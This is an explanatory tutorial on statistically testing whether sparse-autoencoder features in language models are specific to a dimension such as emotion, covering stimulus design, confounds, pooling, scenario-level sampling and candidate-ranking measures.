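# Testing whether a learned feature in a language model is specific to a semantic dimension

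## What a feature is and what "specific" can mean

A *feature* of a language model is a quantity that can be computed from the model's internal numbers for any piece of text. Researchers often name a feature "the emotion feature" or "the formality feature" after seeing that its value is higher on one kind of text than on another. Testing a feature for specificity means checking how accurate that name is, for example whether an "emotion feature" tracks emotion rather than informality, text length or a few words that emotional writers tend to use. This is done by comparing the feature's values on sets of texts that differ in controlled ways, using ordinary statistics.

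### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A *neuron* is a single position in such a vector, at a point where the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each position separately.

Looking for a neuron that is active on emotional text seldom works, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who compared that neuron's values only on dialogues and encyclopedia entries could easily mistake it for a neuron specific to dialogue.

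One explanation is *superposition*. A space of 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles, and a network can use these to store more features than it has neurons. The drawback is interference: when one feature is present, its neighbours appear faintly present too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rare, so that two seldom occurred together, it stored more than two. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether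 the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful.

Superposition need not be the only cause of neurons with several meanings. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of context, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model has to split its probability among three tokens for the other three kinds, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

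### How a sparse autoencoder computes a feature

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Every direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, and that unit is what most current work means by a feature. Its value on a token with activation vector **x** is

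$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where **w**ᵢ holds the unit's encoder weights, *b*ᵢ is a constant called the bias, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With three dimensions instead of thousands, take weights (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and a bias of −0.3. A token with activations (2, −1, 0.5) gives 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the unit *fires* with a value of 0.5. A token with activations (0.5, −1, 1) gives −0.6, so the unit's value is zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each unit's value by that unit's direction **d**ᵢ and adds everything up:

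$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training pushes this sum towards the original **x**. That alone would not make the values sparse, because ReLU removes the negative values but leaves many small positive ones (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the sum of the values, so that a unit stays at zero unless activating it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million units in this way on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. On an average token, fewer than 300 units had a value above zero. Any given unit is therefore normally at zero, and comparing it across two sets of texts largely means comparing how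 often it takes a positive value, which is rare.

The penalty also shrinks the values that survive. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. The choice of *k* varies a good deal. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 64, while *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025), a study of formality and emotion, keeps 1,024 units out of 50,000.

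TopK matters to a tester because it makes a unit's output depend on the other units. Under plain ReLU, a unit's value depends on its own weights and the token's activations, but under TopK it can drop to zero on informal texts merely because other units have risen above it there. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), the rule ranks values by absolute size, so a strongly negative value can survive unless a ReLU follows. Because of these differences, it helps to check which rule an SAE uses before counting how often a unit "fires".

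An SAE unit also only approximates what the model represents, so some researchers call the unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the thing in the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-unit SAE's reconstructions of them. The model then predicted text no better than one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. An SAE's units depend on its training data too. SAEs trained on chat transcripts have a good unit for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general web-style text tend to lack. So if researchers find no emotion unit, the reason may lie more in the SAE than in the model.

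### Standard error, t-test and p-value

Suppose a tester scores 20 emotional and 20 neutral texts by averaging a unit's value over each text's tokens, and gets group means of 0.9 and 0.5. Forty other texts would have given slightly different means. The *standard error* of the difference estimates how much the difference would vary from one such sample to the next. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is √(0.4²/20 + 0.4²/20), or about 0.13. A *t-test* divides the difference by its standard error, which gives roughly 3.2 here, and compares the result with what chance alone would produce. The *p-value*, about 0.003 in this case, is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the two kinds of text had the same true mean.

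The p-value depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the difference. With enough texts, even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value, and a large p-value may only mean that there were too few texts. The p-value is also not the probability that the feature has nothing to do with emotion.

### Five claims about an "emotion feature"

Imagine an SAE unit that someone has labelled the emotion feature. The label could stand for any of these claims:

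1. Difference: the unit's value differs between emotional and neutral texts.
2. Specificity within a design: it differs in that way, and formality does not change it beyond a stated margin.
3. Monosemanticity: the unit fires on nothing but emotion, over everything the model may read.
4. Coverage: the unit fires on all emotional text.
5. Effect on output: the model uses the unit to produce emotional text.

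A t-test like the one above is enough to show a difference if the texts match in other respects. If the emotional texts are chatty messages and the neutral ones are business reports, a unit that responds to informality will also pass the test.

Testing specificity within a design requires texts of all four combinations: formal and emotional, formal and neutral, informal and emotional, informal and neutral. If the unit averages 0.9 on both emotional sets and 0.1 on both neutral ones, the result fits the claim that it is specific to emotion. Suppose it instead averages 1.6 on informal emotional texts and 0.2 on formal emotional ones. The emotional average is still 0.9, so a test that pooled the two sets would not reveal that most of the response depends on informality. The tester therefore has to estimate the effect of formality and also check for an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of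 emotion depends on the level of formality. A large p-value for formality does not prove that formality has no effect. Even a clean result covers only the two dimensions in the design, and the unit may respond just as strongly to sarcasm or medical advice.

A test for monosemanticity has to start from the unit instead of from prepared texts. The tester collects the passages on which the unit fires, across a broad sample of text, and counts how many are emotional. Bricken and colleagues did this for a unit that responds to Arabic script, which can be identified from the characters alone. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fired. That share ranged from 25% where the unit was barely active to 98% where its value was above 5, so even in this favourable case the unit is close to monosemantic only when it fires strongly. Emotional passages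 can't be identified from their characters, so a person or another model has to judge each one.

Success on prepared texts does not reliably predict the result of that count. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotional states a character was in from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. On dialogues not used in training, it was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of five kinds of scenario, where guessing would give about 7%. They then searched a large collection of natural documents for the passages that activated it most, and found little discernible emotion in them. SAE units can fail in the same way, although this classifier was not one.

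Monosemanticity does not guarantee specificity within a design either. A unit that fires only on informal outbursts of joy responds only to emotional text, but its value also depends heavily on formality. If the emotional stimuli are letters of condolence, the unit's value may be the same for them as for neutral stimuli.

Coverage measures how often the unit fires when the concept is present. The tester gathers many kinds of emotional text, chosen without looking at the unit, and calculates the share on which it fires. In five random examples, the Arabic-script unit did not fire on the common prefix "al-", but a different Arabic unit did. An emotion unit could likewise fail to fire on grief because the dictionary has a separate unit for it.

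*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures such gaps. For each unit, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the ten activated the unit. Among 1,347 units that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations do not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for real examples. Still, a high score on this sensitivity measure does not establish the coverage claim. If every passage that activates the emotion unit is about grief, the new passages will be about grief too, and the unit can score perfectly while missing all joy and anger. A unit that fires on every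 token would also score highly, because it fires on all emotional text.

None of this evidence shows whether the unit affects the model's output. An SAE is trained only on activations, and Bricken and colleagues note that its units could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the network's function. Researchers test for an effect by changing the unit's activation. Fixing it at a high value (*clamping*) shows whether the unit can push the model towards emotional text. Setting it to zero while the model processes ordinary emotional text shows whether the model was relying on it. A positive result from either test does not show what else activates the unit.

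A feature may affect output at a token that doesn't look emotional. Sofroniew and colleagues measured activations along emotion directions (again averages over stories, not SAE units) at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The values there had a correlation of 0.87 with those over the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. A judge looking for emotional words would count a unit that fired on such a colon as a false alarm, although the unit might be doing what its label describes.

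Few of the five claims follow from others. Specificity within a design includes a difference by definition. Monosemanticity and coverage together guarantee a difference in any set that contrasts emotional with neutral texts, because the unit then fires on every emotional text and on no neutral one. Even then, the unit could fire more strongly on informal emotional texts than on formal ones.

### Sensitivity and specificity in two literatures

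The word "sensitivity" has two meanings in these papers, which adds to the confusion. Bricken and colleagues call a unit sensitive if it is usually on when its concept is present, and Tian and colleagues use the word in much the same way. Claflin reports a feature's "ANOVA sensitivity", which is how strongly its value varies across the conditions of an experiment, as measured by the *F* statistic; the highest was 26.72. (ANOVA, the analysis of variance, extends the t-test to more than two groups.) A unit with the same positive value on every text is sensitive to emotion in the first sense, because it is on for all emotional texts, but it has no ANOVA sensitivity. A unit that responds to only one of four kinds of emotional text is not sensitive to emotion in the first sense, but it may have a large *F*.

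*Coverage* is the safer name for the share of a concept's instances on which a feature fires, and "ANOVA sensitivity" is best written out in full. "Specificity" also has two meanings. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. use it to mean that the concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active, which is the standard behind monosemanticity. In a factorial experiment, it means that the feature responds to one tested dimension and not to the others. The phrase *specific within a design* makes clear that this second claim covers only the dimensions tested.

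## Writing the stimuli

Badly chosen texts can make a unit look specific to emotion when it isn't. For example, the emotional texts may be longer than the others, or the set may include no formal texts.

### Choosing the dimension and its rivals

The tester first has to decide what counts as emotional. A text can express the writer's own feelings, report another person's, or describe a situation that would upset most people without mentioning any feeling. The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude respond to all three. An SAE unit may respond to only one. If the stimuli mix the three without labels, a unit that fires strongly but only on first-person distress will look like a weak emotion unit. The tester also has to define the neutral level, for example as "the same events, with no feeling stated or implied".

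Next, the tester lists other properties that tend to change with emotion and that the feature might respond to instead. Emotional writing is often less formal, more heavily punctuated and about different topics. The tester varies the most plausible of these properties as separate factors and holds the rest constant.

A feature can look more specific than it is if the control texts contain an unlabeled rival dimension. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) re-examines a study that looked for a "pain direction" in 25 language models by subtracting the average activations for control sentences from those for sentences about pain. Some of the controls described fear. This direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for fear, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the study instead built both directions against the same set of neutral sentences, the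 cosine rose to 0.58. Subtracting the fearful sentences had removed much of what pain and fear have in common. Fear should have its own cells in the design so that its effect can be measured.

Crossing dimensions means writing equal numbers of texts for every combination of their levels. Crossing formality with emotion makes half of the emotional texts and half of the neutral texts formal, so the effect of formality cancels out when the emotional texts are compared with the neutral ones. Sofroniew and colleagues crossed 171 emotions with 100 topics so that no topic appeared with only one emotion.

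### One scenario in four versions

Take the sale of a family home. A first draft of the four versions might look like this:

| Version | Text | Words | Contractions | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, neutral | The agent has confirmed that the sale of our house will be completed on Thursday. | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal, emotional | I am deeply saddened that the sale of our beloved house will be completed on Thursday. | 16 | 0 | 0 |
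| Informal, neutral | House sale's going through Thursday. | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Informal, emotional | I'm gutted, can't believe the house is gone Thursday!! | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Only the informal emotional texts have exclamation marks. A unit that only counted exclamation marks would average 1 on both the emotional and the informal texts, and 0 on both the neutral and the formal texts. It would seem to respond to both dimensions and to show an interaction between them. A unit that responds to contractions would look like a formality unit. So might a unit that responds to length, because the formal versions average 15.5 words and the informal ones 7.

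A second draft removes these differences:

| | Neutral | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The agent has confirmed that our house sale completes on Thursday. I have spent the evening working in the kitchen. | The agent has confirmed that our house sale completes on Thursday. I have spent the evening crying in the kitchen. |
| Informal | So the agent rang and yeah our house goes on Thursday. Just been working in the kitchen the whole evening. | So the agent rang and yeah our house goes on Thursday. Just been crying in the kitchen the whole evening. |

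Every version now has two sentences and 20 words, with the same people, place and day. The number of tokens needs a separate check. Within each register, the emotional and neutral versions differ by only one word.

Some confounds remain. The informal versions drop the "I" from the second sentence, which matters if the unit tracks first-person text. Words like "yeah" have to stay because they make the text informal. Informal writing without contractions is slightly unnatural, so instead of banning them, the tester can use contractions in half of the texts in every cell, including the formal ones, to keep them from correlating with either factor. The same works for exclamation marks.

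The most serious weakness is the word "crying", because a unit that fires only on that word would separate these versions perfectly. Inserting the word into unrelated text would expose such a unit, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses this kind of token injection. The stimuli should also include many scenarios that convey feeling in different ways, such as a letter the writer can't finish, a shaking hand, or a shout of relief, which makes it harder for a unit to separate the versions by detecting a single word. Each scenario needs several wordings so that no result depends on one phrase.

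### Checking that the manipulation worked

People who write stimuli are poor judges of them because they know what they meant. Independent raters should see the texts in random order, without the cell labels, and score each one for both emotion and formality. In both registers, the emotional texts should score higher on emotion than their neutral counterparts and the same on formality. If the formal neutral texts average 6.3 out of 7 for formality and the formal emotional ones 5.2, the emotional content has made the texts less formal, and a unit that responds only to formality would appear to respond to emotion.

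*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checks of this kind on model-written stimuli, along with expert review and a pretest for unintended confounds. Interpretability researchers often check less. Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 stories for each pair of emotion and topic, or 205,200 in all, and checked them by reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions. They acknowledge that their emotion directions probably still carry some confounds from the stories.

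When one text fails a check, the tester should rewrite it or drop all four versions of that scenario. Dropping only the failed text undoes the crossing, because the conditions no longer share the same scenarios. This happened in the stories Barenholtz used, which came from an independent replication of the Claude study. The replication covered 12 emotions and 100 topics, but it discarded 493 of its 1,300 texts, almost all because they named the emotion they were supposed to avoid naming. That left between 41 and 91 stories per emotion, so the emotions no longer had the same topics.

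### Minimal pairs, templates, natural text and model-written text

A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ only in the property under test. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao et al., 2025) is the largest recent collection for SAE work, with 50 pairs for each of 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each feature, the team wrote five sentences that contain it, then changed each as little as possible to make a counterfactual without it. For example, "My grandmother was a nurse" became "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which removes the linking verb. Language models expanded the five pairs to 50, people edited the results, and the volunteers who built the English and Chinese sets reviewed each other's work.

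The rules require each partner to be grammatical and to keep the meaning, but some published examples break these rules. For verbs formed with a suffix, "He was able to stabilize the situation" is paired with "He was able to stable the situation". A unit that responds to grammatical errors would respond differently to the two sentences. Another edit adds words by changing "solidify their position in the market" to "make their position in the market solid". Even careful reviewers miss such problems, so measuring length and counting errors in each cell after the review is worthwhile.

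LinguaLens pairs vary one property at a time, so on their own they can show that a unit responds to a property, but not that it responds only to that property. Jing and colleagues therefore also tested some units on rival constructions. Their past-tense unit fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of the endings *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* and *-ness*. This rules out a unit that responds to word endings in general, but not one that responds to other signs of past time, such as "yesterday". Emotion pairs can't keep the rest of the meaning fixed, even when their wording is nearly identical. For example, someone who spent the evening crying did something different from someone who spent it working.

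*Templates* extend the idea to many items by keeping a sentence frame and changing what fills a slot. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for the direction in a model's activations that makes it decline to answer, and compared templates with the common practice of taking the two kinds of text from separate datasets. One template pair was "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which is ambiguous, and the same question about "the 2006 film". Directions computed from template pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions computed from unmatched datasets, for all three kinds of refusal they studied. This fits the idea that unmatched datasets mix other differences into the direction, but the test questions were also template pairs, which may have favoured the template directions. Two texts with the same frame can also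 differ in content beyond the intended dimension. In one of their pairs, the slot changes from picking a lock to drafting a meal plan, so the topic changes along with the harmfulness.

A template can change a prompt's meaning while keeping almost all of its words the same. Sofroniew and colleagues used "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and raised the dose from safe to dangerous. If an emotion direction responds to the dose, it can't be responding to emotional vocabulary, because the prompt contains none. Templates like this cover few emotional situations, since few depend on a number.

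Natural text contains the variety a model encounters in use, but some cells of the design are hard to fill (formal emotional writing is mostly condolences, complaints and speeches), and each source has its own topics and layout. A tester can search a large corpus for texts that match on length and rated formality, but choosing the matched subset is itself a risk. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a study of spoken-word recognition, counts selecting items from a larger pool among the flexible decisions that can produce false positives. Writing down the selection rule before computing any activations removes most of that flexibility.

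Language models now write many stimulus sets because they can fill a large crossed design with little effort. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) crossed 23 emotions with 25 topics and had Claude Opus 4.5 write five stories for each combination, 2,875 in total. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) gives a prompt for sets of four sentences that cross two grammatical factors, with one word making the critical difference. It helps to request the whole set at once so that the model can keep the scenario fixed across cells. If it writes each cell separately, the informal versions may also have younger characters and lighter subjects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a similar problem in psychological experiments on language models, where raising one variable leads the model to infer that related background variables have changed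 too.

Many of these projects forbid the writer model to use the emotion word or its synonyms. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* argues that, with input texts free of emotion words, differences in activation can come only from the model's emotion mechanism. Barenholtz's results show that such a ban isn't enough when the texts differ between emotions. He replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a corpus, and averaged them over each story, ignoring word order. These averages identified the right emotion from twelve in 41% to 51% of stories that avoided naming it, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. A story about grief uses words about funerals and empty rooms even if "grief" never appears. The same method provides a quick check on a new stimulus set. If averaged word vectors can distinguish the emotional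 cells from the neutral ones, a feature could do so from vocabulary alone.

For a test of formality and emotion, a sensible approach is to have a model write scenarios in complete sets of four, which people then edit and raters score. A smaller set of natural texts can test whether the result holds outside the designed scenarios.

### From tokens to one score per text

Suppose the finished set has 40 texts of 50 tokens each. The unit has a value on each of the 2,000 tokens, but a t-test on 2,000 values would be wrong, because tokens in one text resemble each other. They share a topic and a style, and the model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between texts. If each text has *m* tokens, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor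 called the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 2,000 tokens are equivalent to about 127 independent ones. A tester who ignores this gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of √15.7, or about 4, and a t-value that should be 1 comes out as about 4. Longer texts hardly help, because 40 texts of any length are equivalent to at most 40/0.3, or about 133, independent tokens. Using 80 texts of 50 tokens raises the equivalent to about 255.

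The simplest remedy is to *pool* the token values into one score per text and compare texts. Mean pooling averages the values, and max pooling keeps the highest. If a unit fires on one token of a 20-token text, with a value of 6, the mean is 0.3 and the maximum is 6. A unit with a value of 0.3 on every token has the same mean, but its maximum is 0.3. The mean therefore suits properties spread over a whole text, such as formality, while the maximum suits a unit that fires on a few telling words.

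A unit's mean and maximum activation over a text both depend on the text's length. If a unit has an activation of 6 on one token and zero on the rest, its mean over a 50-token text is 0.12, and the mean falls as the text gets longer. The maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high value. If a unit fires on 2% of tokens at random, it fires at least once in 33% of 20-token texts and in 64% of 50-token texts.

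Max pooling has a further problem at the start of a text. Language models often produce enormous activations at a few positions, largely regardless of topic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports 62 features in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B that help reconstruct these activations and fire almost exclusively on the beginning-of-sequence token. The maximum of such a feature would be nearly the same for every text, however it responded to the other tokens. Leaving out the first position cut the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in that model. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so testers who exclude the first position should still check where the maxima occur.

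Sofroniew and colleagues and *Reading Between The Lines* both averaged from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotional content of a story should be apparent. The 20-word texts about the house sale are too short for this, so they would need longer versions or a different rule. The tester has to fix the rule before comparing the cells, because trying several and keeping the best raises the chance of a false positive.

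### Why scenarios are a sample

Even after pooling, texts from the same scenario are not independent of each other. Forty rewordings of the house sale can show very precisely how a unit responds to that house sale, but almost nothing about how it responds to emotion in general.

Psycholinguists have known about this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers were generalising to language as a whole while using statistics that treated their chosen words as the only ones of interest. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that psychologists still make this mistake and draw sweeping conclusions as a result. *Fixing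 the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares using few stimuli to running a brain-imaging study with five highly variable people in each condition. Many researchers accept experiments with that few stimuli, although most would distrust a study with that few people.

The problem is at least as serious for language models. A psychology experiment samples both people and stimuli, but a test of one feature in one model samples only texts, because there are no participants and the same text gives essentially the same activations every time.

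To see what this does to the standard error, suppose a design has *S* scenarios, each with *W* wordings, and the tester computes an emotional-minus-neutral difference for every wording. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true emotion effect from one scenario to another, and σ the standard deviation between wordings of the same scenario. The average difference then has the variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{SW}$$

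Adding wordings to each scenario shrinks only the second term. With τ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, five scenarios with 40 wordings each give a standard error of 0.18. Treating the 200 differences as independent would give about 0.045, a quarter of the correct value. Forty scenarios with five wordings each use the same number of texts but reduce the standard error to 0.07.

The tester can average over the wordings to get one emotion effect per scenario, then run the t-test on those effects. A *mixed-effects model* serves the same purpose without averaging, because it estimates the variation between scenarios along with the effect. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains how to add stimuli to such a model as a second source of random variation. A third option is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random redraws of the data. Barenholtz redrew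 whole topics 2,000 times, so his intervals reflect how much the result would change with other topics. None of these methods can make up for scenarios that are all alike, so a test on forty stories of bereavement can't show whether the result holds for other situations.

### Discovery and confirmation sets

Before looking at any activations, the tester divides the stimuli into a *discovery set*, for picking candidate features, and a *confirmation set*, for testing them. A feature chosen from thousands for its large difference will show a larger difference on the texts used to choose it than on new ones. Jing and colleagues scored their selected units on the same sentence pairs they used to rank them, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. Itai and colleagues computed their directions from 64 pairs and tested them on 128 others.

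The tester should split the texts into discovery and confirmation sets by scenario. With 40 scenarios, four cells and three wordings, there are 480 texts, and each set gets 20 complete scenarios. If the tester shuffled the 480 texts instead, almost every text in the confirmation set would have other versions of its scenario in the discovery set. Texts containing "crying" would then appear in both sets, so a unit that responds to that word could be selected in the first and wrongly confirmed as an emotion unit in the second.

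Barenholtz shows how much the split between training and test data matters. He trained simple predictors to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from language-model activations and from word vectors. When he tested them on randomly chosen places, they explained roughly half to nine-tenths of the variance. When he held out one whole continent at a time, they all did worse than guessing the average location. The random split had shown only that the predictors could locate new places within regions they had been trained on.

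His split for the emotion stories held out 25 of the 100 topics, the same ones for every emotion. A stricter split for formality and emotion would also avoid using the same emotional expressions in both sets. For example, if "crying" appears in the discovery scenarios, the confirmation scenarios would convey sadness without it.

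## Choosing candidates among thousands of features

An SAE often has 16,384 units or more, and each has a score on every text in the discovery set. The tester ranks the units by how much their scores differ between conditions and keeps a few as candidates. The choice of candidates depends on how the difference is measured, because a unit near the top of the ranking under one measure can be far down under another.

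### Six ranking measures

Suppose the discovery set has 100 emotional and 100 neutral texts. A rare, strong unit fires on 10 emotional texts and 1 neutral text, with a value of 8 each time. A frequent, weak unit fires on every text, and its scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1.2 on emotional texts and 1.0 on neutral ones, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. In the table, x̄ is the mean score, s the standard deviation, n the number of texts in a group and f the share of texts on which the unit fires. Subscript 1 stands for emotional texts and 2 for neutral ones.

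| Measure | Formula | Rare, strong unit | Frequent, weak unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | x̄₁ − x̄₂ | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Welch's *t* | (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Cohen's *d* | (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2) | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| ROC-AUC | P(X₁ > X₂) + ½P(X₁ = X₂) | 0.545 | 0.76 |
| Ratio of firing frequencies | f₁ / f₂ | 10 | 1 |
| Variance across cells | Σ(x̄ₖ − x̄)² / K | 0.13 | 0.01 |

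Cohen's *d* is the mean difference in units of a typical standard deviation. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random emotional text scores higher than a random neutral one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The variance across cells is the average squared distance of the K cell means from the overall mean. Here K is 2, but the measure works for any number of cells. Dividing this variance by the variation within cells gives, up to a constant, the omnibus *F* of ANOVA.

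Mean difference, ratio and variance across cells rank the rare unit first, while *t*, *d* and AUC rank the frequent unit first. The mean difference and the variance across cells depend on a unit's scale, so a unit whose values reach 50 outranks a similar one whose values stop at 5. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale but ranks rare units lower, because their values are mostly zeros with a few large ones. AUC also ranks rare units lower, because a unit that fires on a share *c* of the emotional texts and on no neutral text has an AUC of 0.5 + *c*/2, however strongly it fires.

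With *n* texts in each group, *t* is *d* × √(*n*/2), so *t* and *d* rank the features in the same order. Only *d* is comparable between studies of different sizes. When the texts come in matched scenarios, the tester should calculate *t* from the per-scenario differences instead.

The ratio of firing frequencies is unstable for units that rarely fire. A unit that fires on one emotional text and no neutral text has an infinite ratio. Adding 0.5 to each count reduces this to 1.5/0.5, or 3, while a unit with counts of 10 and 0 gets 21. Subtracting one frequency from the other also avoids the division by zero.

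No measure is best for every purpose. A feature that fires rarely might be a precise detector of grief, while one that fires often might respond to something only slightly more common in emotional writing. Ranking by *d* or AUC to choose some candidates and by firing frequency to choose others includes both kinds.

### How recent studies choose

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE units that distinguish basketball players, films, cities and songs that a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They had Google's open Gemma 2 models complete facts about each entity. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Each unit's score was the share of known entities on whose last token it fired, minus the same share for unknown entities. To find units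 that signal an unknown entity, they reversed the subtraction.

They calculated this score separately for the four types of entity and ranked each unit by its lowest score. A unit with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would rank below one with 0.5 on all four. The same method works for formality and emotion. The tester computes the emotion effect separately in formal and informal texts and ranks units by the smaller of the two, which keeps out units that respond to emotion only in informal writing.

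Firing frequency ignores how strongly a unit fires. Ferrando and colleagues instead ranked units by *t* for a subtler contrast, between questions that a chat model went on to answer correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They again used each unit's lowest value across entity types. The top unit separated right from wrong answers on held-out questions with an AUC of 0.73.

Neither ranking shows that the units it selects are used by the model. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) checks this for the top known-entity and unknown-entity units, and treats it as a separate question from whether those units can steer the model.

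With more than two conditions, a tester can measure how concentrated a unit's firing is. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, calculated how often each unit fires on tokens in each of 15 languages, divided these frequencies by their sum to get shares *p*ₖ, and took the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k$$

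A unit that fires equally often in all 15 languages has an entropy of ln 15, about 2.7, and one that fires in a single language has an entropy of 0. If a unit fires on 40% of French tokens, 10% of Italian ones and none in the other languages, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.5.

Entropy doesn't measure how often a unit fires overall, so a unit that fires only once, on a French token, also gets a perfect 0. Andrylie and colleagues therefore kept only units that were active on more than 10% of the tokens and 98% of the examples in at least one language. They also required each unit to fire less than half as often in every other language as in its top language. Of about two million units in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met these conditions. They then identified the language of texts in a separate dataset by counting which language's units fired, and this worked about as well as fastText,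 a standard classifier.

Ferrando and colleagues used the opposite filter, dropping any unit that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a general text collection. Most of the Pile is English, so this filter would remove a unit for English that met Andrylie's conditions. A filter that suits one concept can remove all the good candidates for another, so the tester should choose the filter with the concept in mind and report it.

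The same ranking methods work on the positions in a model's own activation vectors. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure called a *localizer* from brain imaging. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, ran Welch's *t*-test on every position in every layer, and kept the 1% with the highest *t*, which is about 1,310 of the 131,072 positions in LLaMA-3-8B. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies the procedure to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and repeats the main analyses with the top 0.5% and the top 5%. It compares the absolute values of activations because an activation can be strongly negative, but this makes no difference for SAE units that end in a ReLU, since their activations are never negative.

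A rule that keeps the top 1% of units always returns 1% of them, whether or not any responds to the contrast, so showing that the chosen units matter requires a separate test. AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled the top 0.125% of units and found that scores on three language benchmarks fell, with an effect size of 0.8. Disabling the same number of random units had an effect size of 0.1.

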